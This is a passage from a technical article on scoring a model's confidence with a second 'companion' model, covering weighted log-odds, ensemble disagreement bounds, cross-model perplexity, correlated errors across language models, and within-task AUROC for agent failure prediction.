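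For example, suppose the large model gives wolf a probability of 0.80 and husky 0.20, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the companion gives wolf 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two models use independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives 28 to 3, or a probability of 0.90 for wolf. If both models instead give wolf 0.80 because of the same snowy background, multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, or 0.94, which counts the snow twice. The weights on the two models' log-odds should then sum to 1, which keeps the combined probability at 0.80.

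Most pairs of networks are somewhere in between. The wolf-and-husky model from signal detection theory can be extended to cover them. Each network reduces a photograph to one number, whose mean differs between wolves and huskies by $d_L$ for the large model and $d_C$ for the companion. Both numbers have a variance of 1, and their random errors have correlation $\rho$. The best weights on the two models' log-odds are then

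$$a = \frac{1 - \rho\, d_C/d_L}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad b = \frac{1 - \rho\, d_L/d_C}{1-\rho^2}$$

With $d_L = 2$ (84% accuracy) and $d_C = 1$ (69% accuracy), they are:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Large model's weight $a$ | Companion's weight $b$ | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 86.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 84.9% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 84.1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the companion's number is a noisier version of the large model's, so it adds nothing. In general, $b$ reaches zero when $\rho = d_C/d_L$, so the weaker the companion, the more independent its evidence must be to get a positive weight. Above that correlation, the ideal weight is negative, because the companion then helps to estimate the noise that both models share. Duos don't allow negative weights, so the companion gets a weight of zero.

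These weights assume calibrated models. Ordinary fine-tuned language models are so overconfident that the fit shrinks both weights far below 1, which makes the overlap in evidence hard to see. The weights are easier to interpret for the better-calibrated BLoB models that Akturk and colleagues tested, where the large model's weight stayed near 1. The companion's weight was near zero on RACE and SciQ, as the theory predicts if the large model already had all of the companion's evidence.

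### How much disagreement is enough?

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, prove a related result for classifiers that vote, with the most popular class as the answer. Their disagreement-error ratio (DER) is the rate at which two randomly drawn members give different answers, divided by the members' average error rate. Their ensemble improvement rate (EIR) is the share of the average member's errors that voting removes. With $K$ classes,

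$$\text{DER} \;\ge\; \text{EIR} \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{DER} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

If the members are wrong 10% of the time and disagree on 4% of inputs, the ratio of disagreement to error is 0.4, and voting can remove at most 40% of the errors. If they disagree on 15% of inputs and there are two classes, voting must remove at least half of the errors. With a thousand classes, the lower bound guarantees no improvement until the ratio exceeds about 1.5. The proof requires what the paper calls competence, which means roughly that close votes are right at least as often as they are wrong.

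In experiments, improvement rose almost linearly with the ratio, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. Voting helped little, however, when the team fine-tuned 25 copies of the language model BERT, each with its own pre-training, on seven text tasks. The ratio was below 1 on every task, so separate pre-training doesn't guarantee useful disagreement.

The bounds don't apply directly to duos. They compare the vote with the average member, but a duo has to beat its large model. In the ConvNeXt pair, the average error rate is 18.1%, while the large model's is 15.9%. In a weighted vote between two classifiers, the one with more weight always wins, so the companion could never change an answer. Adding logits avoids this because it accounts for how strongly each network favours a class. The theory is also about the number of mistakes, whereas AUROC can improve without any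 answer changing. For duos too, though, a given amount of disagreement helps more when the models make few mistakes.

### The same questions or the same mistakes?

Two findings about language models seem to conflict. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a model tends to be a better source of confidence scores for another model's answers if the two succeed on the same questions. The correlation with GPT-4's successes was 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 but only 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version, a worse source of confidence scores. Gorbett and Jana found that their signal, the second model's perplexity on the first model's answer, was strongest when the second model did not share the error. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B's average perplexity on OLMo-7B's answers was 154 times as high when only OLMo was wrong as when both were right. OLMo's own entropy barely differed between these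 cases.

Borrowed confidence measures how difficult a question is, so it works if both models struggle on the same questions. Perplexity measures how much the second model disagrees with a particular answer, so it works if the second model doesn't repeat the first model's mistake.

A companion can meet both conditions because two models can fail on the same questions but give different wrong answers. Suppose both models know the answers to the same 60% of four-option questions and guess independently on the rest. Each is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between their successes is 0.64, but the companion repeats only a quarter of the large model's mistakes. Borrowed confidence would have an AUROC of 0.93 if the companion is unsure whenever it guesses, compared with 0.82 for checking whether the answers match. If the large model's mistakes were instead confident misconceptions that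 the companion didn't share, borrowed confidence would be useless, but disagreement would catch nearly all of them.

The two Llama 2 correlations are weak evidence about difficulty. The larger version is also more accurate, which could make it a better source of confidence for other reasons. Differences in accuracy also limit how strongly two models' successes can correlate. Given the average accuracies, the highest possible correlation with GPT-4 is about 0.72 for the larger version and 0.57 for the smaller one, so accuracy alone explains part of the gap between 0.39 and 0.19.

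On MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, the second model's entropy doesn't depend on which letter the first model chose, so it measures only difficulty. On average, it raised AUROC by 0.03 over the answering model's own entropy, while cross-model perplexity raised it by 0.13. Most of that larger improvement therefore came from disagreement between the models.

### Does the second model have to be more accurate?

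Gorbett and Jana also examined how the AUROC of cross-model perplexity varies with the accuracy gap, meaning the second model's accuracy minus the first's. They left out pairs with a gap of five percentage points or less.

| Questions | Pairs | Rank correlation between gap and AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA, with a passage to read | 12 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | 15 | −0.22 | 0.43 |

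Some researchers conclude that a more accurate second model helps on TriviaQA, where the second model needs knowledge that the first lacks, but that on MMLU a second model of similar ability from another family is enough.

The MMLU conclusion is too strong. The analysis left out two pairs that had almost equal accuracies and whose AUROCs were only 0.58. Including them raises the correlation to 0.32 on MMLU, which is still not significant, and to 0.71 on TriviaQA.

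The second model's accuracy also appears to matter more on MMLU than the gap does. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.90 in the 11 pairs where the second model was right at least 62% of the time, but only between 0.56 and 0.58 in the four pairs where it was right 56% of the time or less. These numbers come from only a few different models, but they suggest that a second model has to know the subject reasonably well before its disagreement is useful evidence of an error.

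Spotting a wrong answer seems to require less knowledge than giving the right one. The smaller Llama 2 answered only 47% of Shrivastava and colleagues' questions correctly, but its confidence was about as good as GPT-4's stated confidence, or better, at predicting GPT-4's errors by their main measure (1 minus AURC). Mixing the smaller model's confidence with GPT-4's stated confidence gave 66% of the gain from using the larger Llama 2 in the same way.

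In Gorbett and Jana's pairs the second model was never the weaker one, so these patterns may not hold for a typical duo.

### Are capable models' mistakes becoming more alike?

If the best models increasingly make the same mistakes, it will be harder to find one that can check another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the overlap expected by chance given their accuracies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a developer or architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared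 neither.

These results are mainly a warning about checking one leading model with another. The trend may affect a small companion less, since it isn't a leading model. But if most of a strong model's remaining mistakes are ones that every model makes, because of misleading questions or errors in shared training data, a small companion will probably make them too. Some shared "mistakes" may also be errors in the answer key, which we shouldn't expect any confidence score to detect.

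### Three ways to fail

The most obvious danger is that both models make the same mistakes, and Gorbett and Jana attribute their worst result to this. They used Qwen2.5-7B to score Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA (with a passage), where the two models' accuracies differed by only one point. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, so wrong answers tended to look less surprising than right ones, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847.

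Other numbers in their tables make this explanation doubtful. Qwen's entropy on the same answers had an AUROC of 0.766, so it did contain useful information about them. When a model always picks its most probable token, its perplexity and entropy normally rise together. But on Mistral's own answers, its perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.30, while its entropy had 0.847. This suggests a problem with the perplexity score, perhaps caused by the wording of the answers or the way the text was split into tokens.

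Similarly, when Qwen read OLMo-7B's answers to these questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.466, although Qwen was 13 points more accurate than OLMo. Checking whether Qwen's own answer matched OLMo's had an AUROC of 0.849. Qwen evidently did not share most of OLMo's mistakes, but perplexity did not detect the disagreement. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how much harm shared errors do.

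A companion can also fail on inputs that only the large model can handle. If the companion is unsure about all of them, it does little harm, but if it is confidently wrong, it lowers the scores of the large model's right answers. Abstract algebra comes close to testing this for borrowed confidence. The larger Llama 2 got 24% of the four-option questions right, no better than guessing, while GPT-4 got 48%. Llama 2's confidence still predicted whether GPT-4's answers were right with an AUROC of about 0.62, slightly above the 0.60 for GPT-4's own stated confidence. Neither figure is precise, because there were only about 100 questions, but Llama 2 may have recognised hard questions even though it couldn't answer the easier ones.

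The third problem is weights fitted on unrepresentative data. Suppose a duo has weights of 1 and 0.3, fitted on daytime photographs, and at night the companion's logit for wolf is always 5 higher than for husky. This adds 1.5 to the gap in favour of wolf on every photograph. If the large model favours wolf by 1, the probability of its answer rises from 0.73 to 0.92. If it favours husky by 1, the probability of its answer falls from 0.73 to 0.38. These changes don't depend on whether the answer is right, so they make the ranking worse. With two classes, temperature scaling could not change the ranking.

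Too little data is a milder form of the same problem, and it affects the companion's weight more than the large model's. When Akturk and colleagues refitted a duo on random samples of about 120 science questions, the large model's weight averaged 0.162, with a standard deviation of 0.020. The companion's weight averaged 0.043 with the same standard deviation, which is almost half the average.

### Detecting errors or just difficulty?

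A score can have a high AUROC even if it doesn't separate right from wrong answers to the same task. Suppose a model attempts an easy task ten times and succeeds nine times, then attempts a hard task ten times and succeeds once. If every easy attempt is scored 0.9 and every hard attempt 0.1, the AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90, but right and wrong attempts at the same task get identical scores. Testing whether a score reflects more than task difficulty requires comparing right and wrong attempts at the same task.

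Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, does this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. At each step, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. No companion was involved, but the test would work for any confidence score. The pooled AUROC compares all steps of successful attempts with all steps of failed ones. The between-task version uses only each task's average confidence, and the within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. For the first three steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the results were:

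| AUROC | Before training | After training, four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

All four methods rewarded the agent for stating confidence that matched the final outcome, and all four raised the pooled AUROC. But within-task AUROC didn't clearly improve. On the 7 to 13 tasks per method that had both successes and failures before and after training, it fell by 0.026 to 0.092, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. With so few tasks, a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. The pooled gain seems to come mostly from recognising earlier which tasks the agent will fail.

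Results were better in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where training raised within-task AUROC by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. Both 95% intervals were above zero. The gain disappeared when measured over the full attempt.

Hathidara limits the main comparison to early steps because a step's position can also inflate AUROC. Over all steps in ALFWorld, a score that ranked later steps lower, based only on the number of steps taken, did at least as well as the trained agents' confidence. Over the first three steps, that score was no better than guessing.

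The same test would be easy to run on companion models. It needs several answers to each question, some right and some wrong, which could come from sampling a language model repeatedly or from fine-tuning copies of a classifier with different random seeds. Borrowed confidence would have a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it depends only on the question. Cross-model perplexity and duos could score above 0.5. Gorbett and Jana scored only one answer per question, so their AUROCs mix the two abilities.

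A score that measures only difficulty can work well for sending hard questions to a person, but a system that generates several answers to one question and picks the best needs a score that can tell those answers apart.
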